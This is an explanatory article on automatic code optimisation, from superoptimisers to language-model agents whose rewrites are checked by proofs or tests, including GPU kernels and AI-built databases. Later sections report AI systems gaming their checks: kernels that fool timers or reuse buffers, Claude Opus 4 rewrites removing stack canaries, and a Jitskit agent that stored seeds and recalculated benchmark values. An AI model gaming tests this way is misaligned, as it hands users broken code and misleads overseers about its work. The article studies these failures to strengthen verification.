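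Automatic rewriting is much older than language models. In 1987 Henry Massalin described a "superoptimizer", a program that tried every sequence of machine instructions, shortest first, until it found one that computed a given function. It found a way to compute the sign of a number (−1, 0 or 1) on Motorola's 68000 family of processors in four instructions with no branches. The first instruction doubles the number, which pushes its sign bit into a carry flag, and the other three turn that flag into the answer by adding and subtracting. Such code is hard for a person to think of, but exhaustive search soon becomes impossible as sequences get longer. With 100 possible instructions, there are ten billion sequences of five.

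In 2013 Eric Schkufza, Rahul Sharma and Alex Aiken replaced the exhaustive search with a random one in a system called STOKE. It gives each candidate program a cost:

cost = error + running time.

The error counts how many bits of the output are wrong on a set of test inputs, and the running time is an estimate based on the instructions used. At each step STOKE makes a random change, such as replacing an instruction or swapping two of them. If the cost does not rise, STOKE keeps the change. If the cost rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability

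e^(−βΔ),

where β is a fixed number. With β = 0.1, STOKE would accept a rise of 10 about 37% of the time and a rise of 50 less than 1% of the time. Accepting some bad changes lets the search cross from one good program to a very different one, even if every program in between gives wrong answers.

A program that passes all of STOKE's tests may still be wrong, so STOKE runs a validator on the final result. Wei, Suresh and colleagues note in *SuperCoder* (2025) that the need for formal verification has restricted such methods to small programs, mostly without loops.

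Souper, a superoptimiser for LLVM's IR, uses a solver to find replacements as well as to check them. The solver looks for a replacement that works on the inputs seen so far, then for an input on which that replacement fails. It adds the failing input to its list and tries again until it finds no failures. Souper does not support memory access, floating-point numbers or vectors. It can also be slow. Mukherjee and Regehr report in *Iago* that Souper took about 24 hours on 128 processor cores to go through SQLite, a database with about 54,000 lines of code.

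DeepMind's AlphaDev, published in 2023, used reinforcement learning to build assembly programs one instruction at a time, with rewards for speed and for correct answers on test inputs. Its discoveries include the routine libc++ uses to sort three numbers. Ye and colleagues list AlphaDev among the systems that check their results by testing. For a problem this small, however, testing can prove a routine correct. If the routine only compares and moves its inputs, its behaviour depends entirely on their relative order, and three numbers have 13 possible orders, counting ties.

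### CryptOpt: a random search with a proved checker

Cryptographic libraries spend much of their time multiplying large numbers modulo a fixed prime. Programmers have often written this code by hand in assembly because compiled code was too slow. CryptOpt, which Joel Kuepper, Andres Erbsen, Adam Chlipala and others presented in 2023, finds fast versions by random search and then proves them correct.

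It starts from the output of Fiat Cryptography, an earlier tool that turns a mathematical description of the arithmetic into a list of simple operations on machine words. A Coq proof shows that the list computes the right result, and the list contains no loops or branches. CryptOpt then works as follows:

1. It translates the list into assembly code.
2. It makes a random change. It may move an operation to another position, as long as the operation still comes after the results it needs, or use a different instruction for the same operation.
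3. It times the old and new versions on the actual processor and keeps the new one if it is at least as fast.
4. After many repetitions, it passes the fastest version to a checker.

The checker runs the assembly code on symbols instead of numbers, so each output becomes a formula in terms of the inputs. It does the same with the original list, puts the formulas into a standard form and accepts the code only if they match. For example, a + b and b + a have the same standard form, as do doubling a number and shifting it left by one place. The researchers proved in Coq that if the checker accepts two programs, they always give the same results. Nobody has to trust the search or the timing measurements, but the trusted base still includes Coq, the model of the processor's instructions and the statement of what the arithmetic should compute.

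This works well because CryptOpt makes only changes that ought to preserve the result, so the checker needs to recognise only a few kinds of change. STOKE's search, by contrast, passes through incorrect programs. CryptOpt's method would not extend easily to code with loops, where the formulas could grow without limit.

CryptOpt produced the fastest known arithmetic for two widely used cryptographic curves on recent Intel processors. It did this by exploiting details that the instruction set does not specify, such as how long each instruction takes and which instructions can run at the same time. Only the code's speed depends on these unstated assumptions about the processor. The code may be slower on a different processor, but it will still be correct, because the proof relies only on the instruction set's specification.

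### Small rewrites from language models

A language model can suggest replacements that an exhaustive search would take too long to reach. *LPO* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to find optimisations that LLVM has missed. The tool takes short sequences of instructions from programs that LLVM has already optimised and asks the model for a better version. It runs the suggestion through LLVM's optimiser, checks whether it looks worthwhile, and has Alive2 compare it with the original. If the suggestion has a syntax error or Alive2 finds a counterexample, the model gets the error message and one more attempt.

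In one example, the code limits a number x to the range from 0 to 255. LLVM's code took the smaller of x and 255, treating x as unsigned, and separately tested whether x was negative, returning 0 if it was. The model proposed taking the larger of x and 0, then the smaller of that result and 255, which needs one fewer instruction. Its first version had a syntax error, which it corrected when given LLVM's error message, and Alive2 proved the new version correct. Souper couldn't have found this improvement because it doesn't support LLVM's unsigned minimum instruction.

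Xu and colleagues tested LPO on 25 missed optimisations that people had reported to LLVM after the language models' training data ended. LPO found 22, compared with 15 for Souper and 3 for the superoptimiser Minotaur. LPO's total combines five runs with each of six language models. The best single model found 21 across its five runs but averaged 15.6 per run, about the same as Souper. LPO and Souper also find different optimisations. LPO later found 62 possible improvements that the researchers reported to LLVM's developers, who had confirmed 28 and fixed another 13 by publication. Souper missed 26 of these 41, and Minotaur missed 31.

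LPO turns every value that a sequence takes from elsewhere into an argument of a small function, so Alive2 has to prove the rewrite correct for all possible values. The rewrite is therefore safe wherever the same sequence appears, but it cannot use facts about the surrounding code.

Mukherjee and Regehr's tool Iago also has a language model suggest rewrites for Alive2 to check, but showing the model Alive2's counterexamples did not work at all, and telling it to try again worked a little. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a second attempt with feedback raised the best model's average from 10.4 to 15.6. This gain doesn't show whether counterexamples help, because the feedback also included syntax errors and the baseline had no second attempt.

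Iago instead uses a solver to repair the model's suggestions. It keeps the structure of the suggested code but blanks out the constants, and the solver looks for values that make the code correct. Iago found 7.4% fewer optimisations than Souper, but 35.7% of those it found were new.

A proved rewrite may still be of little use. In one case, Iago was optimising code that runs only when x equals y. It replaced the test `(x & ~y) == 0` with `x == y`. Both tests are always true there, so the proof succeeded, but replacing the test with `true` would have been better. The proof is valid only where x equals y, and Iago records this condition with the rewrite.

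LLVM's developers also have to consider how a new rewrite interacts with the existing ones. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) explains that they may reject a correct rewrite if it complicates the compiler without making programs noticeably faster. Mukherjee and Regehr warn of a worse problem: the compiler may never finish. They mention a rule that replaces a flipped bit with 1 minus the bit. If another rule changes the subtraction back into a flip, the compiler can alternate between them forever. Each rule has a valid proof, but the proofs compare only the code before and after one rewrite, so they don't show whether the rewriting ends.

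### Whole functions and loops

In *LLM-VeriOpt*, Fang, Kang and colleagues gave their model more code at a time. They found that a model given only one block of a function cannot determine which results later blocks will need. Functions have strict interfaces, so a whole function usually contains all the information the model needs.

They also used Alive2 in training. Their model has only 3 billion parameters, and they trained it by reinforcement learning to perform the same kind of small simplifications as InstCombine, one of LLVM's passes. In the first stages of training, the reward for each attempt was

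r = t(1 + a(1 + m)) + b.

Here t is 1 if the answer has the right format, a is 1 if Alive2 proves it correct, and m is 1 if it is identical to InstCombine's output; each is otherwise 0. The term b measures similarity to InstCombine's text on a scale from 0 to 1. A well-formatted but wrong answer scores between 1 and 2, a correct answer that differs from InstCombine's scores at least 2, and an exact copy scores 4. A correct answer therefore always scores higher than one that is only similar, but the similarity score lets the model learn even when all its attempts are wrong. A later stage of training rewarded faster code instead of imitation.

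Before this training, Alive2 could confirm 73% of the model's answers, but most of these were copies of the input. Afterwards it confirmed 90% of 4,386 answers, and fewer than 2% were copies. If Alive2 does not confirm an answer, the system keeps the original function. The optimised functions ran on average 2.30 times as fast as unoptimised code, compared with 2.39 times for InstCombine. The model's version was faster than InstCombine's for 20% of functions and slower for 23%. Choosing the better version for each function gave a 17% improvement over InstCombine alone.

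Checking makes a weak model safe to use, but its suggestions may still not be useful. In *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026), a language model learned to imitate Wyvern, a tool that delays calculations until a program needs their results. The model usually made the same changes as Wyvern or fewer, and on average its programs took nearly twice as long to run.

Fang and colleagues found a couple of cases in which Alive2 gave the wrong verdict, probably because of its limited treatment of loops. They think such cases were rare because InstCombine does not make complex changes to loops and their reward did not encourage any. A reward for faster loops could lead a model to write the kind of code on which Alive2 is least reliable.

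Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Vectorizer*, did work on loops. They asked GPT-4 to rewrite 149 loops from a standard benchmark so that each vector instruction handled eight numbers at once. Compilers often refuse to do this because they cannot rule out that one repetition of the loop depends on another. For 125 of the loops, at least one of up to 100 attempts gave the right results on random inputs. The researchers then applied Alive2 to these 125:

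| Result | Loops |
|---|---|
| Proved correct | 57 |
| Proved wrong | 37 |
| Undecided | 31 |

Of the 149 loops, 38% had a proved vector version, and nearly a third of the versions that had passed the tests were wrong. One of the faulty versions always read eight elements of an array c, although the original loop read an element of c only when a condition failed. The extra reads could cause undefined behaviour that the original avoided, but the tests had not exposed this.

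The 57 proofs also depend on two assumptions that the original functions do not need. The researchers assumed that different arrays never overlap and that the number of loop iterations is a multiple of the number the vector code handles at once. Suppose a loop sets a[i] = b[i] + 1 for every i below n, and a simple vector version handles eight elements at a time. If n is 10, the vector version writes six elements too many. If b starts one place before a in memory, the original loop reads each value it has just written, but the vector version reads eight values before updating any of them. Alive2 found the overlap problem, and the researchers removed it by specifying that the arrays are separate. Anyone using the optimised function in a larger program first has to check every caller against both assumptions or add code that handles the other cases. Some of the functions proved correct ran up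 to 9.4 times as fast as compiled code, but that figure does not include any such extra code.

Other systems rely partly on a language model's judgement. T-LLM (2026) combines CBMC, which checks a program's behaviour up to a fixed limit, with a language model that acts as a judge. Ye and colleagues report a false-acceptance rate of 33.8%. Such a judge may be useful for filtering suggestions, but it cannot replace a proof.

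### Code that only has to pass tests

Wei and colleagues' SuperCoder handles longer programs by testing its rewrites instead of proving them correct. They collected 8,072 assembly programs that GCC had compiled from programming contest solutions at -O3, its highest standard optimisation level. The programs averaged 130 lines and had about nine tests each. Wei and colleagues then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to make the programs faster. The model's reward was zero if the new program failed any test, and otherwise equal to the speedup.

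The trained model's code passed all the tests for 95.0% of the 200 programs kept out of training, up from 61.4% before training. On average, it ran 1.46 times as fast as GCC's code, counting any program that failed or was slower as no gain. Claude Opus 4, the best of the 23 untrained models, passed for 51.5% of the programs and averaged a 1.43 times speedup.

The tests cover 96% of the lines and 87% of the branches in the evaluation programs. But a line that works on a few inputs can still be wrong on others, as Taneja and colleagues' results show. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a formal check would be better but say existing checkers cannot handle the loops and branches in their programs.

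Some of the changes also affect things that the tests don't measure. About a quarter of Claude Opus 4's successful rewrites removed stack canaries. A stack canary is a value that the compiler places next to a function's return address and checks before the function returns. Writing past the end of an array usually changes this value, and the program then stops before an attacker can take control. Ordinary tests don't write past the end of an array, so they still pass when the check is removed, and the program runs faster. A proof based on the C source code would allow the removal too, because writing past the end of an array is undefined behaviour in C. To rule it out, someone would have to add the protection to the specification.

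In another example, Claude Opus 4 replaced a loop that counts the 1s in a binary number with `popcnt`, an instruction that does the same in one step. This is an improvement on processors that have the instruction, but the earliest 64-bit x86 processors lack it, so GCC avoids it by default. The new program therefore relies on an assumption about the processor that is not in the C code and that tests on a modern machine cannot reveal.

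AI systems can make such changes at several levels at once. *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (2026) describes ACCLAIM, in which language-model agents rewrite a program at three levels of abstraction, with ordinary compiler passes in between. Another agent writes tests to look for mistakes. The design would allow a verification agent to replace it, but the paper leaves that to future work.

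### Faster programs with proofs

Ye and colleagues avoid the limits of automatic checkers by requiring the AI to write a faster function and prove that it always gives the same result as the original. The AI writes both the function and the proof in Lean, which then checks the proof. Because Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, the theorem is about the same function that runs.

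The agent has an incentive to cheat, since its task is to get fast code accepted. The checker therefore copies the agent's work into a fresh version of the project, where the original function is unchanged. It rejects new axioms and any code that would make the program run something other than the function in the proof. With these precautions, it would be safe to show the agent the inputs used to measure speed, although the researchers kept them hidden in the experiments. The agent could tune the program to those inputs, but the program would still have to be correct on all others, because the proof covers every input. If tests were the only check, the agent could store the right answers to the known inputs and return wrong answers for the rest.

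They first tried 189 separate functions from a benchmark called Verina, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent found faster versions of 156 of them, with proofs. One function finds the longest increasing sequence that can be picked from a list without changing its order. For each number, the original tries both including it and leaving it out, which can take 2ⁿ steps for a list of n numbers. The agent's version works backwards through the list, storing the length of the best sequence that starts at each position, and takes about n² steps. It ran more than 4,000 times as fast on the test inputs. To prove the two versions equal, the agent had to find a statement connecting the stored lengths to the original's choices, for every remaining part of the list and every number that might have come before it.

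Most gains were much smaller. The median speedup over all 189 functions was 1.117, and differences of this size can be hard to measure. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which identical programs appeared to differ in speed by an average factor of 1.12. They reduced this problem by timing the old and new versions alternately in nine pairs of runs. The larger gains are more convincing. 71 functions became more than 1.25 times as fast, including 38 that became more than twice as fast.

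Complete applications were harder, because few exist in Lean. The researchers therefore built Aqueduct, a system in which AI agents translate programs from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean. They translated 40 projects and chose 17 for optimisation, in which the agent produced 92 faster functions with proofs. One removed duplicates from a list in a single pass, where the original had searched the whole list again after every addition. Another prepared a set of search terms once, instead of once for each item.

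The proofs cover only part of the path from the original program to the one that runs.

| Step | Evidence that it is correct |
|---|---|
| From the original program to the Lean version | Tests only |
| From the Lean version to the optimised Lean version | A proof for each rewritten function |
| From optimised Lean to machine code | Trust in the Lean compiler and its supporting software |

Across all 40 projects, the Lean versions passed 87.68% of the tests that the originals passed. The Lean version of 7-Zip, a file-compression program, passed only 62.74%. If the translation loses a feature, the optimised program loses it too, and the proof doesn't detect the loss. Ye and colleagues suggest proving that the translation matches the original, which would require an exact definition of the original program's language.

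The optimised Lean translations are also slow, taking on average almost seven times as long to run as the originals (0.148 times the speed). The experiment shows that AI agents can optimise realistic code with proofs, but translating a C program into Lean would not yet make it faster.

### Why faster functions were not enough

The 92 functions became 1.864 times as fast on average, but the applications became only 1.120 times as fast. An application also spends time in code that the agent did not change. If a function takes up a share p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole application becomes

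1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. With s = 1.864, a function that takes 23% of the running time would give an overall gain of about 1.12. Even if that function took no time at all, the gain would be only 1.30. The agents chose functions by reading the code, and Ye and colleagues think that measuring where the time goes might lead to better choices.

Proving each function equal to its old version also limits what an optimiser can change. Suppose several functions in a text-processing module pass text to one another as lists of characters, which are slower than arrays. An agent can make one function use an array internally, but that function must still accept and return lists, so it may have to convert the text each time. The agent would speed up the module more by using arrays throughout. The inner functions would then take and return arrays instead of lists, so it would no longer make sense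 to prove each one equal to its old version.

Ye and colleagues therefore consider rewriting whole modules. Only the functions that the rest of the program can call would have to give the same results as before, and everything else inside the module could change. This would move the abstraction boundary from the single function to the module, which lets the optimiser change more code but requires a larger proof. If other parts of the program also start to use the new arrays, equal results are not enough even at the module's boundary. The agent must then define which array corresponds to which list and prove that every operation preserves this relation. Input and output need a further extension, because Lean does not define what happens when a program reads a file or uses a network.

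This conflict between dividing the work and optimising across the divisions also arises outside Lean. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models in compilers, discusses a system that splits a program into pieces so that a model can translate them one at a time. The survey concludes that this works only if there is no optimisation or all of it stays inside a single piece, and that it is unclear how to extend the method to a whole program. Ye and colleagues propose giving agents the same budget for either many small rewrites or one large rewrite of a module, and measuring which speeds up the application more. They also want to study what happens when programmers later change the surrounding code, since each proof applies only to the version the agent wrote it for.

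## AI-written GPU kernels and systems, accepted by tests

Most large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), where optimisers routinely cross the boundaries between functions. A model runs on a GPU as a long series of kernels, small programs that many threads execute in parallel. Each kernel normally reads its input from the GPU's main memory and writes its result back there, and moving this data often takes longer than the arithmetic.

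### Where the speed comes from

An optimiser can avoid much of this traffic by fusing several kernels into one. In an example from maderix's *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?*, a model multiplies two matrices, adds a bias to the result and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. If the result has n numbers and each step has its own kernel, the first kernel writes n numbers to memory and the other two each read n and write n, for a total of 5n transfers besides reading the original inputs. A fused kernel does all three steps while each number is still in a register, so it transfers only n. But the intermediate results never leave the kernel, so nobody can check the three steps separately.

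Kernels also run faster if they fetch data before they need it. The best fetching pattern depends on the chip and the array sizes. According to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, OpenAI uses its coding agent Codex to find a kernel and a fetching pattern for each array size on its own Jalapeño chip. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes agents that write kernels for the company's recommendation models, which involve a very large number of combinations of model, operation and chip.

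Agents can now beat careful human work on some of these tasks. Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* reports that the company's agents rewrote and fused the kernels of a small Llama language model. Their version generated 2,118 tokens per second on an Nvidia B200, compared with 1,649 for a hand-written "megakernel", which runs the model in a single kernel.

Machine-learning compilers such as Google's XLA have long fused kernels by fixed rules, and their developers now debate how much of this work agents should take over. Klaiber (2026), in *LLMs Will Not Replace AI Compilers. They Will Call Them*, argues that a language model should direct a compiler's passes instead of translating programs itself, because translation by the model would take far more computation and nobody could verify the translator. Klaiber still expects models to write many of the kernels.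 The developers of the open-source compiler TVM also want agents to keep using a small, stable compiler. Otherwise, they say in a 2026 article by Barber, *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, agents would have to reinvent the intermediate representation and its tools each time. Besides saving that work, a shared representation would help with correctness. Alive2 can compare two versions of a function only because both are in LLVM's IR, whose rules are at least roughly fixed.

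### The usual test

Alive2 itself is little help with GPU kernels, because it doesn't handle interacting threads. Rounding is another obstacle, because a fused kernel often adds numbers in a different order from the original. The results then differ slightly, so a proof of exact equality would fail.

Developers therefore usually rely on tests. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, gives an AI system a module written in PyTorch, the standard Python library for machine learning, and asks for a faster replacement. Its original check runs both versions on five random inputs, all of the same size, and accepts the replacement if every output satisfies

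|new − old| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |old|.

The tests then serve as the contract, and the AI system can gain speed from anything they fail to notice.

*CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) describes such a search with more than a thousand agents working at once on 235 problems from another benchmark, SOL-ExecBench. On the 209 problems with public leaderboards, the agents' kernels ran 4.40 times as fast as the reference versions. Checks outside the model, not the agents, decided which kernels were correct. Dumoulin found that the rate of reliable timing measurements limited the search more than the number of agents did.

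### Tricking the timer

Some kernels score well by exploiting the harness, the program that runs the tests and the timer. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, mention three tricks that appeared in Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer (2025) and CUDA-L1, two AI systems that write kernels in Nvidia's CUDA language:

- A kernel can return a "lazy" result, which is only an instruction to calculate the answer later. If the timer stops when the kernel returns, it misses the calculation.
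- If the input never changes, a kernel can save its first answer and return it again.
- A kernel can reuse its output buffer, the memory that holds a result, instead of asking for new memory each time.

The last trick can also break a program that uses the kernel. Shah and Shrestha found a matrix multiplication that returned its result in the same memory on every call, which contributed to its recorded speedup of 4.04 times. If a caller keeps the first result and calls the kernel again, the second result overwrites the first.

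Similar problems had already appeared in early 2025, when the evaluation group METR tested AI agents on KernelBench. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* describes one implausibly fast solution. METR believes the solution allocated uninitialised memory and received a block that still held the correct answer the reference version had just computed. METR also discarded 17 solutions that used CUDA streams, which are separate queues of work for the GPU. A timer that tracks only one queue can stop while work in another is still running.

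Some of the tasks were flawed, and METR removed 45 of the 250 it considered. In some flawed tasks, every output lay between −0.01 and 0.01. METR's test allowed an error of 0.01, so a kernel that always returned 0 would have passed. Another task took the average of a softmax, a function that turns n numbers into n positive numbers adding up to 1. The average is always 1/n, so a kernel can return 1/n without reading the input numbers.

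A stricter harness can stop most of these tricks. *KernelAudit* (2026) divides the contract for a kernel-writing task into duties about results, implementation and measurement. For example, if a kernel calls PyTorch's own matrix multiplication when the task requires a custom one, its outputs are right but it breaks the duty about implementation. This matters much more to someone comparing AI systems than to someone who only needs the answer.

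### An audit of accepted kernels

A kernel can also pass a genuine test and still be wrong on inputs the test doesn't cover. Ye and colleagues cite an audit by Shah and Shrestha that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the kernels an optimisation system had accepted.

The kernels came from Dr. Kernel, a public collection of 8,920 examples for training language models to write kernels. Shah and Shrestha selected common operations such as matrix multiplication and softmax. The collection has no separate record of correctness, so they took a recorded speedup as a sign that the system had accepted a kernel, and kept only kernels that had one. After they removed kernels they could not test or compile, 2,638 remained.

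They then ran ten checks, each comparing the kernel with the PyTorch module it was meant to replace. The table gives the failure rates for four of the checks, counting only the kernels to which each check applied.

| What the kernel must do | Failed |
|---|---|
| Return "not a number" (NaN) or infinity wherever the original does | 34.2% |
| Work on arrays of other sizes | 18.1% |
| Keep a 32-bit running total when adding 16-bit numbers | 13.8% |
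| Give identical results when run five times | 4.9% |

In the audit, 62.1% of the kernels failed at least one check, and 39.5% (1,043 kernels) had a failure that would remain at any tolerance, such as returning an ordinary number instead of NaN. KernelBench's standard check accepted 1,487 kernels that the audit rejected, and rejected only 14 that the audit accepted.

NaN is the result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0, and most arithmetic on it gives NaN again. A kernel can easily lose it by accident. For example, a kernel that computes ReLU as "x if x > 0, otherwise 0" turns NaN into 0, because NaN > 0 is false, whereas PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN. Of the 1,043 kernels, 868 lost a NaN or infinity in this or a similar way. Without the check for lost NaNs and infinities, the total would be 229 kernels, or 8.7%, instead of 1,043.

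So the headline figure depends on whether the contract requires a kernel to pass on NaN. Shah and Shrestha acknowledge that a kernel's author may never have meant to support such inputs, but they argue that a drop-in replacement has to do what the original does. They add that when a calculation goes wrong during training, NaN spreads through the model and engineers notice, whereas a kernel that replaces it with 0 hides the error. They found two bugs in their own code because their kernel passed NaN on. Still, a kernel with this fault gives the right results if a model's values always stay finite, so the 39.5%, which is the share that breaks a strict contract, overstates how many would give wrong answers in ordinary use. The 8.7% leaves out kernels that fail only on arrays of a new size or lose too much precision.

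Seven of Shah and Shrestha's own kernels passed their audit, after it had exposed a missing size check in one of them. They also examined 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 clearly broken, 8 wrong or acceptable depending on the tolerance, and 7 outside the audit's scope. When they audited 213 kernels from Sakana's archive, they found faults in 20.2%, not counting failures at lower precision, for which those kernels were not designed. Most of the faulty kernels failed on arrays of a different size, and only one gave wrong values at the original size. The failure rate varies between collections, and neither is a sample of the kernels that companies run in production.

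Production kernels have faults too. *SentryWard* (2026) describes a tool for formally verifying "warp-specialised" kernels, in which different groups of threads do different jobs, such as loading data and calculating. Of 189 configurations, the tool verified 105 and flagged 64 for possible errors. In 22 of the 64, it could not prove that the kernel had finished using a piece of memory before releasing it. Developers confirmed and fixed faults in widely used libraries, including CUTLASS and FlashInfer. Two more configurations gave different results from their reference versions on some permitted inputs. The tool could not handle 17 others, because their execution path depends on the data, and it ran out of resources on one.

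### Why tolerances do not combine

Even a kernel with none of these faults will differ slightly from the original because of rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits. Near 10⁸, neighbouring numbers are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸. The order of the steps therefore affects the answer:

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

A GPU kernel splits a long sum among many threads, which changes the order of the additions. So some difference from the original result is normal, and the tester has to decide how much to allow.

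Shah and Shrestha set the limit from the way rounding errors build up. When a kernel adds N numbers, the errors are partly positive and partly negative, so the total error tends to grow with the square root of N. They allow about

4 × ε × √N × (the scale of the values),

where ε is the relative precision, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for 32-bit numbers. For a sum of 4,096 values with a scale of 1, the limit is about 0.00003. KernelBench's fixed allowance of 0.01 is more than 300 times as large.

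A tighter limit makes each test better, but it does not make the results combine. Refinement is transitive, but closeness is not. If A is within 1% of B and B is within 1% of C, A can be about 2% from C. Suppose a model has 60 stages, each of which passes on the relative error in its input and may add 1% of its own. The final result can be too large by a factor of

1.01⁶⁰ ≈ 1.82,

which is an error of 82%, although every stage passed its test. If the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel, and a typical total is nearer 8%.

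The error can exceed even 82%, because some stages magnify errors. Suppose a stage subtracts 99 from 100, and earlier rounding has turned these numbers into 98.01 and 101. Each input is off by 1%, but the answer is 2.99 instead of 1.

To combine such results, an engineer needs two numbers for each stage. If a stage multiplies the error in its input by at most L and adds at most δ, then

error out ≤ L × error in + δ,

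and the engineer can apply this formula stage by stage. The usual test gives both versions of a kernel the same input, so it measures only δ, and only on a few examples. Ye and colleagues suggest proving a bound on the error instead of exact equality. They add that too loose a bound carries the same risk as an incomplete specification.

Engineers can also test the whole model at once. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, confirmed that models running on OpenAI's chip did as well as models running on Nvidia's chips on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Such a test covers the combined errors of all the kernels, but it detects them only if they change enough answers, and it doesn't show which kernel caused them.

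### Testing in exact arithmetic

Mirage, a superoptimiser for GPU programs that Mengdi Wu, Zhihao Jia and others presented in 2025, treats whether two formulas agree as a separate question from rounding. It searches at three levels together: the series of kernels, the blocks of threads within each kernel, and the individual threads. Threads in a block share a small, fast memory, so an arrangement at one level can make a different arrangement worthwhile at another.

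For example, many language models divide each row x of a matrix by a number r that measures its size, then multiply the result by a matrix of weights W. The value of r depends on the whole row, so if the division comes first, the multiplication has to wait. But

(x / r) W = (x W) / r,

so the division can come last. One kernel can then load each piece of x once and use it for both r and xW. An optimiser that improved the division and the multiplication separately would not find this.

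Mirage checks such a change by running both versions on random whole numbers modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. This arithmetic is exact, so the order of additions makes no difference. If both versions use only addition and multiplication, each computes a polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on a random input with probability at most d/p, a guarantee that random tests on ordinary numbers don't give. If d is 10 and p is about a million, a wrong version has at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing one test, and at most about a 1 in 10 billion chance of passing two independent tests.

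Mirage extends the method to division and to a limited use of exponentials, which softmax needs. The method doesn't cover operations such as ReLU that depend on which of two numbers is larger, because remainders have no suitable order. It also cannot detect rounding errors. In exact arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ and (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 both equal 1, so the check would accept either as a replacement for the other.

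### The database that stopped storing data

When an AI system writes a complete program, it can optimise across every internal boundary, while the tests check only the program's external behaviour. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Jitskit, which uses agents to build key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. Given a description of the hardware, the expected workload and the required properties, the agents repeatedly design, write, test and criticise a program. Jitskit's stores were faster than four established systems on all 18 specifications, with speedups of up to 4.6 times over the best of them, at a median cost of $63 each.

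In an early run, one store suddenly became about six times as fast after roughly a dozen rounds without progress. A human reviewer found a random-number generator in the code that reads values. The benchmark had produced each test value from the key and a small seed, and the agent had worked out how. Its store saved only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value on every read. The tests passed because every recalculated value matched the original.

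An example specification from Liu and colleagues shows why this helps so much. It has 250 million keys, 100-byte values and a memory budget of 8 GB. The values take up 25 GB, so most would have to go on a slower disk, but the seeds take up only 4 GB.

In another case, the keys in a test were whole numbers with few gaps. A key-value store normally uses a hash function to turn each key into a position in memory, and it needs a way to handle two keys that get the same position. The agent left out both and used the last binary digits of the key as the position. This worked for every key in the test, but with text keys or widely spaced numbers, the store would have silently returned wrong values.

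Liu and colleagues fixed the first problem by using values that the program cannot recalculate, and the second by scrambling the keys differently in each run. They add that if a customer has closely spaced whole-number keys, the specification should say so, and the same code then becomes a legitimate optimisation.

Some omissions were less obvious. One specification allowed 8 GB of memory but didn't require the index to leave room for anything else. The agent built an index that filled all 8 GB, and the program ran out of memory within 30 seconds. Jitskit now has an "auditor" agent that periodically looks for such shortcuts and adds tests against them, but it can catch only those it recognises.

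Ion Stoica, one of the Jitskit researchers, and colleagues distinguish requirement gaps, where the written requirements leave out something people want, from model gaps, where the tests assume conditions that differ from real use. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, finds both in the store that recalculated its values, since nobody had written that the store must save whatever users supply, and the test values were predictable. The model gap seems more important, because the example specification already says that a read must return the last value written. An attempt to prove this for every possible value would have failed, since the store cannot recalculate a value that a user has made up. The memory problem is a clearer case of a requirement gap, and a proof based on the same incomplete specification would have missed it.

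### A proved database engine

Lao and Trummer required such proofs in *GenDB-V* (2026), where agents write database engines that answer queries in SQL, the standard database language. An earlier system by the same researchers relied on random tests and manual inspection, and *Demonstrating GenDB* (2026) listed the lack of correctness guarantees among its limitations.

GenDB-V fixes the main theorem before the agents start. Let D be a database, S the form in which the engine stores it, and Q(p) a query with a value p that the user can change, such as a date. The agent's program E must satisfy

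Valid(D) ∧ Rep(S, D) ⇒ E(S, p) is a permitted answer to Q(p) on D

for every D, S and allowed p. Valid(D) means that the database obeys its declared rules, and Rep(S, D) means that S represents D. The program may also report that a number has become too large for it to handle. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, checks the proof. The trusted base includes Verus, the Rust compiler and the researchers' definition of SQL, but nothing the agents write.

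The agents may choose the storage format and therefore write Rep themselves. This lets them optimise storage and queries together without relying on unstated assumptions. Suppose the storage code divides a column of numbers into blocks and records the largest number in each. A query for numbers above 50 can skip any block whose recorded maximum is 50 or less. This is safe only if the recorded maximums are correct, so the agent must state this in Rep and prove that the storage code establishes it. An agent might make the job easier by defining Rep so loosely that the storage could lose data. A second theorem prevents this by requiring that no S can represent two different databases.

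Bespoke OLAP also uses AI to write specialised engines, but it accepts them by testing, which did not give the guarantee that the proofs gave. Lao and Trummer built valid databases that broke assumptions in its code, and got wrong answers for 16 of 28 kinds of query. For example, one program had room for only 64 items in an order and failed on an order with 70. They also found a wrong answer, which later versions have corrected, from Umbra, a fast engine written by people.

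### What the speed depended on

The first version of the paper, "Stop Handcrafting Your Engine!", reported speedups of 22 to 61 times over Umbra and DuckDB, another widely used engine. Thomas Neumann, who develops Umbra, examined the code and replied in Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026). Neumann first noted that the queries in one version of the TPC-H benchmark read about 15 GB of data. A computer that reads 54 GB per second needs about 280 milliseconds for that, and Umbra answers all the queries in about 540 milliseconds, so no engine that reads the same data can be 22 times as fast.

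According to Neumann, most of the gain came from work that GenDB-V does while loading the data. One query selects suppliers with high account balances, and GenDB-V had already stored a list of suppliers sorted by balance. Lao and Trummer prohibit stored answers but allow indexes like this one, which databases have long used. The comparison is still uneven because they ran DuckDB and Umbra with their default storage, without tuning it to the queries.

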